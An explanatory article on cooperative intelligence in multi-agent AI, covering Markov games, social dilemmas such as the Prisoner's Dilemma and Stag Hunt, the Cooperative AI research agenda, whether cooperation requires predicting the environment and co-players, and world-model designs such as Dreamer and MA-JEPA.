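# Cooperative intelligence: how AI agents model a shared environment and the intentions of other agents

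## What is cooperative intelligence?

Cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also benefit others, across many environments and with many different partners. The term is used in Cooperative AI, a field that formed around 2020, where researchers look for ways to help people, machines and organisations improve their joint welfare. They study problems ranging from how cars merge on a busy road to how states prepare for a pandemic. They think cooperative intelligence depends partly on predicting how an action will affect a shared environment and what the other agents are about to do.

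### Agents and Markov games

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot, or a program that bids in auctions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy instead of having a person write it. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how desirable the result was), and gradually changes its policy to get more reward over the long run. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the same process with several agents in one environment, often all learning at once.

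The usual mathematical description is the Markov game. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, list its parts. N agents share an environment, which at any moment is in some state s. Each agent has its own set of actions and picks one in every round. The transition function, written

T(s′ | s, a1, ..., aN),

gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the current state is s and the agents choose the actions a1 to aN. Each agent then receives its own reward for the step from s to s′. Every agent's action appears in T, so in general no single agent decides what happens next. And because the rewards are separate numbers, one agent can prosper while another loses.

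A small example from the same paper has two agents and two states, one prosperous and one degraded. In each round, an agent can cooperate by contributing to a public good, or defect and benefit from the other's contribution without making one. The probability that the environment collapses into the degraded state in a given round is 0 if both cooperate, 0.1 if one defects and 0.2 if both do. After a collapse, each agent loses 5 points per round, and the chance of recovery in any round is 0.01. If both agents always defected, the environment would collapse after five rounds on average and then take about a hundred to recover.

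Agents seldom see the whole state. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) therefore uses a partially observable version of the game, in which each round produces a new state and a separate observation for each agent. A policy turns the agent's full history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. The paper also separates the rules of the environment from the population of agents, so that a tester can change one and hold the other fixed.

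In game theory, an agent's best response is the policy that gives it the highest reward, given the other agents' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response, so no agent can increase its reward by changing only its own policy.

### Common interest, conflict and the social dilemma

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort games by how closely the players' payoffs move together. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. The card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked are standard test cases. In a game of pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Researchers usually call these games, such as chess, go and two-player poker, zero-sum because the payoffs add up to zero. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly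 agree and partly clash. Terminology tends to reflect these distinctions. For example, *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (2023) uses "opponent" only for zero-sum games and "co-player" for the rest.

Only pure conflict rules out cooperation, and few possible games are pure conflict. If two players have two options each, and only their ranking of the four outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games. In the vast majority of these, the players have some interest in common. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by teaming up against the third.

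A social dilemma is a mixed-motive situation in which every actor has an incentive to behave selfishly, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. Fisheries and the atmosphere are familiar cases. The smallest one is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use (Row's payoff comes first):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
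| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. Row does half a point better by defecting either way, and the same holds for Column. So both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

Neither player here is missing any information. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that no amount of extra understanding or communication would help in a single round. It would help if one player could make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does.

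Repetition also changes the game. Suppose Column plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Row's previous move. If Row defects once and then returns to cooperation, Row gains 0.5 now but loses 1.5 in the next round, when Column retaliates. Steady cooperation is therefore better for Row as long as Row values the next round at more than a third of the present one. But Row will only take the later loss into account if it expects Column to retaliate, so predicting the co-player matters in the repeated game in a way that it did not in the single round.

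### *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*

The 2020 paper set the field's agenda. One of its eight authors, Allan Dafoe, was at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The other seven were at DeepMind, including Kate Larson, who was also at the University of Waterloo. They wrote the first draft in August 2019 and finished the current version in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

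They complained that machine learning researchers had spent too much effort on games in which nobody can cooperate. The celebrated results of multi-agent research were in backgammon, chess, go, poker and StarCraft. To check this impression, they sorted multi-agent papers by keyword and counted citations. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Keywords are a rough way to sort papers, as they admit, and citations don't directly measure research effort, but the gap is several-fold.

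Researchers had good reason to focus on two-player zero-sum games, which are unusually easy to handle. A computer can find the solution efficiently, and the solution guarantees a player a minimum result whatever the other side does. Some of the resulting methods were also useful for other games, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker research that later improved algorithms for mixed-motive games. But an agent that has played only two-player zero-sum games has had no chance to learn to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues also considered the problem urgent, because cooperation relies on established conventions and protocols, and a society that deploys many AI systems early may lock in bad ones.

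They name four capabilities that cooperation draws on, and use small games to show what each contributes.

- **Understanding** covers the payoffs and the other player's beliefs, capabilities and intentions. Imagine two researchers choosing a problem to work on. One has a firm favourite; the other is happy with either problem so long as they work together. If the flexible one does not know of the other's preference, they may end up working apart, to the loss of both.
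- **Communication** matters when knowing the payoffs does not settle what to do. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both go after the stag, a hunter who goes for hare gets 0, and one who tries for the stag alone loses 1.2. Both hunting stag is stable, and so is both hunting hare. Announcing "stag" can tip the balance, because a hunter whose partner believes the announcement has every reason to carry it out.
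- **Commitment** is the power to make a promise or threat that others will believe. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talk may achieve nothing, since either can pretend not to hear. A driver who credibly cannot turn leaves the other with only one sensible move.
- **Institutions** are sets of rules, from the convention of driving on one side of the road to formal law. They steer players towards one equilibrium among several, or change the payoffs themselves.

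Understanding is the capability that matters for prediction, and Dafoe and colleagues define it broadly. An agent understands when it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, another agent's behaviour, or the things that contribute to that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. This does not require deliberation. A policy that evolution or trial and error has fitted to the habits of others contains implicit predictions, and these also count as understanding. An agent can also have an explicit model and use its predictions to choose actions.

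"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" lists four things for an agent to understand. The first is the world, meaning the payoffs that will follow from each action. Other agents make these harder to predict, but their actions may also reveal private knowledge about the state of the world. The second is behaviour, meaning another agent's strategy, or how it would respond to each thing one might do. The third is preferences, which are hard to learn even among friends because people cannot fully state their own. Where interests conflict, a player may also have reason to misstate them. The fourth is recursive beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe, including what they believe about oneself. Humans can follow at least seven levels of such beliefs.

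Deeper reasoning about other agents can make cooperation less likely. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, players who reason far enough back from the last round will defect in the first, while players with shallower mutual knowledge may keep cooperating for a while.

### Definitions of the term

*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) defines a similar concept, "cooperative social intelligence", as the ability to perform best in an environment where the other agents share the same rewards. This definition covers only cases of common interest, so it excludes social dilemmas.

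Dafoe and colleagues used the phrase "cooperative intelligence" in 2020 without formally defining it. They contrasted a narrow kind, which solves a limited class of problems and fails when conditions change, with the increasingly general kind humans have developed. The phrase became central in May 2021, when Dafoe, Larson and four others published a comment in *Nature* titled "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research and needed its own science.

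Four of the comment's six authors are trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million philanthropic commitment that aims to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". The Foundation loosely defines cooperative intelligence as the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and acknowledges that those skills still need a proper definition. Its course unit *Cooperative Agents* also describes the formal definition of a cooperative agent as an open research question.

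The introductory post *Cooperative AI*, by a member of the Foundation's staff, gives a sharper definition, in which an agent is cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals in ways that "also promote social welfare", and can do so in many settings and alongside many different agents. Barfuss and colleagues shorten this to the ability to achieve cooperation in a wide range of contexts. Smith and colleagues, who set out to measure the ability in language-model agents, start from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They add the range of co-players as a second dimension and count only goals that represent mutual gains.

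These versions are similarly broad but differ on what counts as success. Suppose one agent gives up one unit of welfare so that another gains three. Total welfare rises, so the act promotes social welfare by one common measure, but it is a mutual gain only if the giver gets something back later.

All of them describe an ability, and an agent may have an ability without using it. In its call for research proposals, the Foundation distinguishes cooperative capabilities (what a system can do) from cooperative propensities (what it tends to do, for example out of a sense of fairness or spite). It also warns that skill at understanding other agents is useful for deception and manipulation as well as cooperation.

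### How it differs from alignment

Alignment is the effort to give an AI system the preferences intended by its human principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" coordination problem, because the principal's wishes take priority over the machine's. In their account, cooperative AI takes the agents' basic preferences as given and deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, where there are several principals and each one's preferences should count. If alignment succeeds, the human and the machine have a pure common interest, which is an edge case for a theory of cooperation.

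Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Suppose two firms each have a perfectly aligned purchasing agent, and the agents meet once in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Each agent defects because defecting serves its own firm, and both firms get 0. A system aligned with everybody's interests might avoid this outcome, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each party's interests, which is also a horizontal problem.

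### Where the two-part formula comes from

*Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023) gives a shorter account of understanding, with two things to understand instead of four. The researchers, at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, trained agents to harvest apples from a shared patch. In discussing the results, they call understanding "both the environmental dynamics and the intentions of the other agents" one of the key elements of cooperative intelligence. They cite Dafoe and colleagues for the point, but the wording is their own, and the pair does not appear in the 2020 paper.

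The first half is fairly accurate. The transition function T describes environmental dynamics, and the 2020 paper treats "dynamics function" and "transition function" as other names for a model of the world. The second half is looser. Dafoe and colleagues mention intentions several times, for instance as one of the mental states covered by theory of mind (the attribution of beliefs, goals and intentions to others), but they don't give intentions a separate heading. An intention is the goal or plan an agent is currently pursuing. A strategy is much broader, since it includes what the agent would do in situations that have not come up.

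An agent sometimes also needs to know what others believe, not just what they intend. Dafoe and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has to deal with a driver urgently trying to cross several lanes, and with a pedestrian walking fast while looking at a phone. Knowing the driver's intention helps the car a lot. The pedestrian's intention may be obvious, but the car needs to work out whether the pedestrian knows the car is there.

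## Why would cooperation require predicting the environment and other agents?

Dafoe and colleagues start with a single agent, which has to predict how its actions will affect its payoff in order to get what it wants. When there are other agents, the payoff also depends on what they do, so it helps to predict their behaviour too. This includes cases where the agents could cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues conclude only that predicting behaviour "can be critical" for reaching outcomes that benefit everyone.

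Cooperation might require prediction in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, an agent's behaviour has to suit its environment and its co-players, but it could come from any process, such as evolution or model-free reinforcement learning, which is trial and error without a model of the environment. In the stronger sense, the agent needs an explicit model to make its predictions. Dafoe and colleagues make only the weaker claim, since they count implicit predictions as understanding.

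*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls it "necessary" to predict other agents in order to know which actions will lead to cooperation, though an implicit prediction might be enough. A design in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pairs a learned model of the environment with an explicit model of the other agents, because a simple predictor treats the effects of partners' behaviour as noise.

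### The assurance game

The simplest example in the 2020 paper is the one-sided assurance game, the story of the two researchers choosing a problem. Column is the one with a firm favourite, problem C, and Row is the flexible one. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability, in Row's view, that Column will choose C. Row should choose C if

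p − 0.1(1 − p) > 1 − p, which means p > 11/21, or about 0.52.

If Row has no idea what Column will choose and sets p at 0.5, C has an expected payoff of 0.45 and D has one of 0.5, so Row chooses D. Column chooses C, and they work apart. Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1.

Row can set p close to 1 if it knows Column's preferences and Column acts on them. C is Column's dominant option, which means that Column does better by choosing it whatever Row does. Column gets 1 instead of 0 if Row chooses C, and 0.5 instead of 0 if Row chooses D. Column therefore doesn't have to predict anything about Row.

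But Row could also learn to choose C by trial and error, without knowing Column's preferences, because over many rounds Row would get 1 for every C and 0 for every D. So the game supports only the weaker sense. Knowing Column's preferences matters most at a first meeting, when Row has no experience with Column, and even then a habit formed with similar partners might be enough.

### The Stag Hunt

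In the Stag Hunt, knowing the payoffs is not enough:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

If q is the probability that the other hunter hunts stag, hunting stag has an expected value of q − 1.2(1 − q) and hunting hare has a value of 0. Hunting stag is better only if q is above 6/11, or about 0.55.

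Even if both hunters know this table perfectly, Row can't deduce Column's choice from Column's payoffs, because neither option is dominant. Column will hunt stag if Column thinks Row is likely enough to do so, which depends on what Column thinks Row expects, and so on. If the other hunter is equally likely to choose either option, stag is worth −0.1 on average, so hunters with no other information will both choose hare and end up in the worse of the two equilibria.

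The hunters need to predict each other's choices, and the payoffs alone are not enough to do that. They could rely on conversation, custom or past hunts, none of which requires an explicit model. Repeated games have the same problem on a larger scale. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that repetition makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma but also creates a vast number of equilibria, and a player still has to work out which one to play.

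### A fishery

Unlike these two games, the fishery in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has an environment that changes. It was designed to test language-model agents. Five fishers share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, and they see one another's catches only afterwards. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Most of the agents tested soon destroyed the stock.

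The safe total catch is the largest amount x that still lets the stock recover by the next month. If the stock is h and grows by a factor of g, then

g(h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h(1 − 1/g).

With 100 tons of fish and a stock that doubles, the safe total catch is 50 tons. This limit depends only on the environment dynamics. If the stock grew by a factor of 1.5 instead, the limit would be 33 tons.

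Whether one fisher can safely catch 10 tons depends on how much the other four catch. If they take 40 tons between them, 10 is the most the fisher can safely take. If they take 20, the fisher could take 30, so stopping at 10 wastes fish. If they take 60, the total is unsafe even if the fisher catches nothing.

An agent that can make only one of the two predictions does badly. Suppose it correctly predicts that the others will take 10 tons each, but does not know how fast fish breed. It sees that the others will leave 60 tons, so it takes 20. The 40 tons left in the lake double to 80. After the same catches in the second month, 20 tons remain and double to 40, and in the third month the fishers empty the lake. The agent has caught at most 60 tons, whereas taking 10 tons a month would have given it 120 in a year.

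Now suppose the agent knows the dynamics but cannot predict the others. It calculates the safe total, assumes an equal split and takes 10 tons. If the other four take 15 each, 30 tons remain and double to 60. The five agents want 70 the next month, so the fish are gone in two months. An agent that could predict both the fish stock and the others could have foreseen this, but it would still have had to persuade the others to take less.

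A fisher could avoid these problems without an explicit model by following a village rule of 10 tons a month, even without knowing where the number came from. The rule implicitly contains both predictions, and it works as long as nothing changes. If three more fishers arrive and follow it, the group will take 80 tons a month and run the stock down. A fisher with an explicit model could work out the new limit of 6.25 tons each in advance, while one who learns by trial and error would have to wait for catches to fall. This is a strong argument for an explicit model when conditions change and mistakes are permanent, but it does not show that cooperation always requires one.

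Good predictions don't remove the temptation to overfish either. Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so the group has to catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50 to bring the stock back to 100. If they share that loss equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. The fifth fisher is then 0.6 tons ahead, and each of the others is 0.4 tons behind. Whether the extra ton leaves the fifth fisher better off depends on how the others react, so that fisher has to predict their responses as well as their next catch.

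### What a Nash equilibrium presupposes

Agents can sustain a cooperative equilibrium only if they have some grasp of one another's strategies, because they need it to judge whether cooperation will benefit them and defection won't. Dafoe and colleagues argue that the idea of a Nash equilibrium already includes this understanding, since each strategy is a best response to the others and so implicitly contains a correct prediction of them.

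*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a rational player who knows the others' choices will pick a best response to them. The players don't need to know that the others also have this knowledge.

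More conditions are needed when players are unsure of each other's choices and can only assign probabilities to them. Two players' expectations form an equilibrium if both players know the game, know that the other is rational, and know the other's expectations. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that any disagreement about probabilities comes from differences in information, and that the expectations are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on).

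These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can "blunder" into an equilibrium without anybody knowing much. In equilibrium, everyone acts as if they had predicted the others correctly, but perhaps nobody predicted anything. This is the weaker sense again. Tit-for-tat is an example. Its first move invites cooperation, its retaliation deters defection, and cooperation can resume after a mistake. It is also simple enough for the other player to recognise. A game theorist might choose it for these reasons, but evolution could produce the same strategy without any reasoning.

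Correct predictions do not make an equilibrium cooperative. In the stag hunt, two hunters who always go for hare predict each other perfectly, but they never cooperate to catch a stag. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is a player's best response whatever they predict the other will do.

### Reaching a cooperative equilibrium

Dafoe and colleagues think it often takes more understanding to reach a cooperative equilibrium than to keep one. Agents who already cooperate can see from experience that it works, while those not yet cooperating must either imagine the better arrangement together or stumble on it.

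Suppose two hunters in a Stag Hunt learn by trial and error, each trying the less usual option one time in ten. Hunting stag earns each hunter 1 if both do it and −1.2 for a hunter who does it alone, while hunting hare earns 0. If they normally hunt stag, stag earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.78 on average, so they keep hunting stag. If they normally hunt hare, stag earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.98 on average, so they keep hunting hare. That estimate is accurate given how the other hunter behaves, but both would earn more if they switched to stag together.

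An agent with an explicit model could consider a joint change of strategy that neither hunter has tried. This step supports the stronger sense more than the earlier steps do, but it doesn't prove that a model is necessary, since some groups learn to cooperate without one. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a sports team that learns to coordinate through long practice. They also point out that learning a model takes considerable resources and that the model can be wrong.

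Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who continually adjust their strategies and can see one another's strategies but not one another's payoffs. They proved that no smooth adjustment rule is guaranteed to bring such players to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

One of their examples has three players in a circle, each with two options and each wanting to differ from the next player. In equilibrium the players randomise, and player 1's equilibrium probabilities depend on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 cannot see. When the other two are each choosing at even odds, any nearby mix for player 1 is the equilibrium mix for some possible payoffs of player 3. Player 1's rule therefore cannot adjust any of these mixes, so it does not correct a small drift. The same is true of the other two players, and the equilibrium is unstable.

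These players know what Aumann and Brandenburger require, their own payoffs and the others' strategies. That is enough for players to be in equilibrium, but not enough for them to reach one. The theorem is about reaching any equilibrium, not specifically a cooperative one. It also has exceptions, including the types of game that the assurance game and the Stag Hunt belong to. Suitable rules always converge in the Stag Hunt, but they may converge on everyone hunting hare.

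### Why agents look behind behaviour

Dafoe and colleagues think it is generally implausible that agents could learn one another's strategies just by watching what the others do, because there are too many possible strategies, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and agents may have reason to mislead.

The number of possible strategies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Column could respond differently to each of the 1,023 sequences of moves that Row might have made so far, counting the empty one before the first round. Even if Column never randomises, there are 2 to the power of 1,023 possible strategies, a number with 308 digits. Playing the game once reveals Column's response to only ten of the sequences.

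Some strategies also look identical as long as both players cooperate. Suppose Row and Column have always cooperated. Column may be cooperating unconditionally, playing tit-for-tat, or playing "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player first defects and then defecting forever. Row can find out which only by defecting, and if Column is playing grim trigger, that defection permanently ends the cooperation.

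An agent learns more from observation if it starts with the right possibilities in mind. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes an earlier result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer, who showed that rational players will learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. But this condition can be hard to meet.

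Foster and Young also found games in which learning from behaviour is bound to fail. In their example, matching pennies, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. A gets a prize if the coins match and B gets one if they differ, and neither knows how much the other values the prizes. If A is confident that B will play tails, A plays tails. But if B predicts equally well, B expects this and plays heads. Foster and Young proved that in games like this, at least one of two rational players never learns to predict the other, whatever method they use. But matching pennies offers little scope for cooperation, and partners who want to be predictable may not have this problem.

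Dafoe and colleagues conclude that agents often benefit from considering the causes of behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and private information. In the assurance game, knowing one fact about Column's preferences removed the need for a long record of Column's choices. This gives an advantage to agents that can infer such causes, but it doesn't show whether they need a separate component to do so.

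### Predictions inside model-free agents

The weaker claim risks being true by definition. If any policy that cooperates well counts as containing implicit predictions, no successful agent could be a counterexample. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in the term "world model", since even an ordinary policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. The weaker claim becomes testable if researchers can recover the predictions from the agent.

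Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for some agents they can. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, an agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then its policy alone is enough to estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

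The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down the transition probabilities. If an agent performs perfectly on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error in the estimate of a transition probability of 0.1 is at most 0.06. So even a very capable agent may poorly estimate the probability of rare events, which could include the collapse of a fishery.

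An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a model that predicts its environment or other agents. For example, a fisher who cares only about this month's catch does not need to know how fast the fish breed.

The proof applies to a single agent that sees the full state of an environment with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. Co-players who are still learning also make the original proof harder to apply, because they keep changing the results of an agent's actions.

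The evidence about predicting partners comes from experiments. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents with a memory to play Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. Nothing in the agent's design or reward specified that it should model its partner.

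The researchers then used a simple linear decoder to estimate the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode the decoder did no better than chance, but it improved as the agent saw more of its partner. The agents also tended to give new partners the job those partners were faster at, which suggests that the agents were using this information. The decoder did much worse on agents that had trained with the same range of partners but had no control over which job the partner did.

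## How does an agent learn the workings of an environment it shares?

An agent can learn from experience in two ways. In model-free learning, it uses the rewards it receives to adjust its policy or its estimates of how good each action is. In model-based learning, it learns a model of how the environment changes, then uses that model to decide how to act.

A classic model-free method is Q-learning. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, give its rule for updating Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s:

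Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The number α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the five-person fishery of *Cooperate or Collapse*, a Q-learning fisher would learn only that large catches lead to lake levels with low values, without separately learning that fish double each month. In the simplest version of Q-learning, emptying the lake at first lowers only the value of the final catch, and the fisher must go through similar months again before the earlier catches lose value too. A model-based fisher could learn the growth rule from a few months of records and then practise in simulation, but if its model is wrong, it will learn the wrong lessons from that practice.

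The main advantage of a world model is that the agent needs less real experience. Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025) point out in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that model-free methods often need millions of interactions. A world model can supply up to 16 imagined steps for each real one.

### Inside a Dreamer-type world model

Many current world models follow a design called Dreamer. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran its third version on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and robot control, with the same settings. This version was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a series of progressively harder lessons.

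Dreamer does most of its predicting in a latent state, which is a compact internal summary of what the agent has observed. At each time step t, it does the following:

1. A recurrent network updates a memory h from the previous memory, latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. A dynamics predictor uses this memory to guess the current latent state, before the agent has seen anything new: ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ).
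3. The observation xₜ arrives, and an encoder combines it with the memory to produce the actual latent state: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
4. From hₜ and zₜ, other networks predict the reward rₜ, whether the episode continues (cₜ), and the observation itself.

The training loss is a number that measures the model's errors, and training changes the networks to make it smaller. Dreamer's loss is L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep, summed over time steps, where

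L_pred = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ]).

The prediction loss L_pred is high when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The other two losses, L_dyn and L_rep, compare the guess in step 2 with the encoder's result in step 3, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The symbol sg marks the part that training holds fixed. In L_dyn this is the encoder's result, so training moves the guess towards it. In L_rep it is the guess, so training moves the encoder's result, more weakly, towards something easier to guess.

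This creates a risk that the encoder will give every observation the same latent state, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The prediction loss counters this by requiring the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The "max(1, ...)" also helps by switching off the other two losses once the gap is smaller than 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

Dreamer then trains its policy, called the actor, inside the model. It starts from a real moment in its records. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the two continue in this way up to a horizon of 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come after that. The actor's loss is

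L_actor = −Σ [ (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) × log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH ].

R is the total return estimated from the imagined rewards and the critic, v is the return the critic predicted, and S is the typical spread of returns. If an action turns out better than predicted, the actor becomes more likely to choose it. The last term gives a small bonus for randomness (H), so the actor keeps exploring.

The critic matters a great deal because Dreamer uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997. If rewards came at a steady rate forever, about 95% of their discounted value would lie beyond the sixteenth step.

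When it acts in the real environment, Dreamer samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "background planning", because the agent has done its planning during training. Later designs such as TransDreamer and STORM replace the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models.

### What several agents change

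Dreamer's formulas include only one action, the agent's own. In a shared environment, the next state depends on every agent's action, and the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of five fishers can catch any whole number of tons from 0 to 20, there are 21⁵ joint actions, or about 4.1 million, compared with 21 actions for a single fisher.

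Each agent also sees only part of the state. Yuan and colleagues note that agents learning independently from such partial views struggle to find the best decisions.

The other agents also change as they learn. From agent i's point of view, the probability of reaching state s′ after its own action is

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, ..., a_N) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions and the product gives the probability of each combination. If the others change their policies, Pᵢ changes even though the environment's own rule, T, stays the same.

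Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish and one fisher takes 10. If the other four take a total of 40, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. Later the four learn to take 60, so the same catch of 10 leaves 30 tons, which grow to only 60. A model based only on records of the first fisher's catches would now predict the wrong result, but one based on records of all five catches would still be accurate.

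Deihim and colleagues add that a model of several agents has more sources of error. The errors build up as the model predicts further ahead, so imagined trajectories often have to be shorter than in single-agent tasks.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

A common response to these problems is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, but afterwards each agent chooses its actions using only its own history. For example, a central critic can evaluate a situation using information from the whole team, while each actor receives only its own part of that information. Agents do not need the critic to act, so developers can discard it after training.

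A central world model is harder to use when each agent must act only on what it can see. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *MA-JEPA*, point out that a policy trained on a latent state combining every agent's information will come to depend on information it lacks after training. For example, a fisher that could see the others' catches during training might learn to take whatever was safely left. It could not follow that policy in a lake where everyone chooses in private.

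The approach also requires somebody to control all the agents during training. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026), a proposal for agents that work with people, notes that nobody has such access to a human partner's policy, goals or observations. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) describes a more decentralised design, in which each agent has its own Dreamer-type model and learns from other agents' messages as well as its own experience.

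### MA-JEPA

Kaplowitz and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, designed MA-JEPA so that a central model could help train the policies without giving them information they would lack after training. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture". An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an observation. MA-JEPA predicts the embedding of the next observation without reconstructing the observation itself, so it doesn't need to keep details that matter only for reconstruction.

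Each agent has a local model that encodes the agent's observation, summarises the agent's past latent states and actions with a transformer, and combines the two into a local state. The policy chooses an action based only on this local state. All agents use the same network weights, but each keeps its own history.

During training, a joint predictor takes the local states and actions of all the agents and predicts the next embedding for each one. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. The main loss for the embeddings is

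L_emb = 1 − cos(êₜ₊₁, ēₜ₊₁),

where ê is the predicted embedding and ē is the embedding of what the agent really observed, computed by a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The loss is 0 when the two point in the same direction. Since MA-JEPA does not have to reconstruct observations, it needs another safeguard against an encoder that makes everything look the same. An extra loss keeps the embeddings spread out, roughly in a bell curve in every direction.

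In imagination, the local model takes the predicted embedding in place of a real one and builds the agent's next state as it would from a real observation. The policy therefore learns from the consequences of everyone's actions, but receives only the kind of state it will have when acting alone. After training, the agents use neither the joint predictor nor the central critic.

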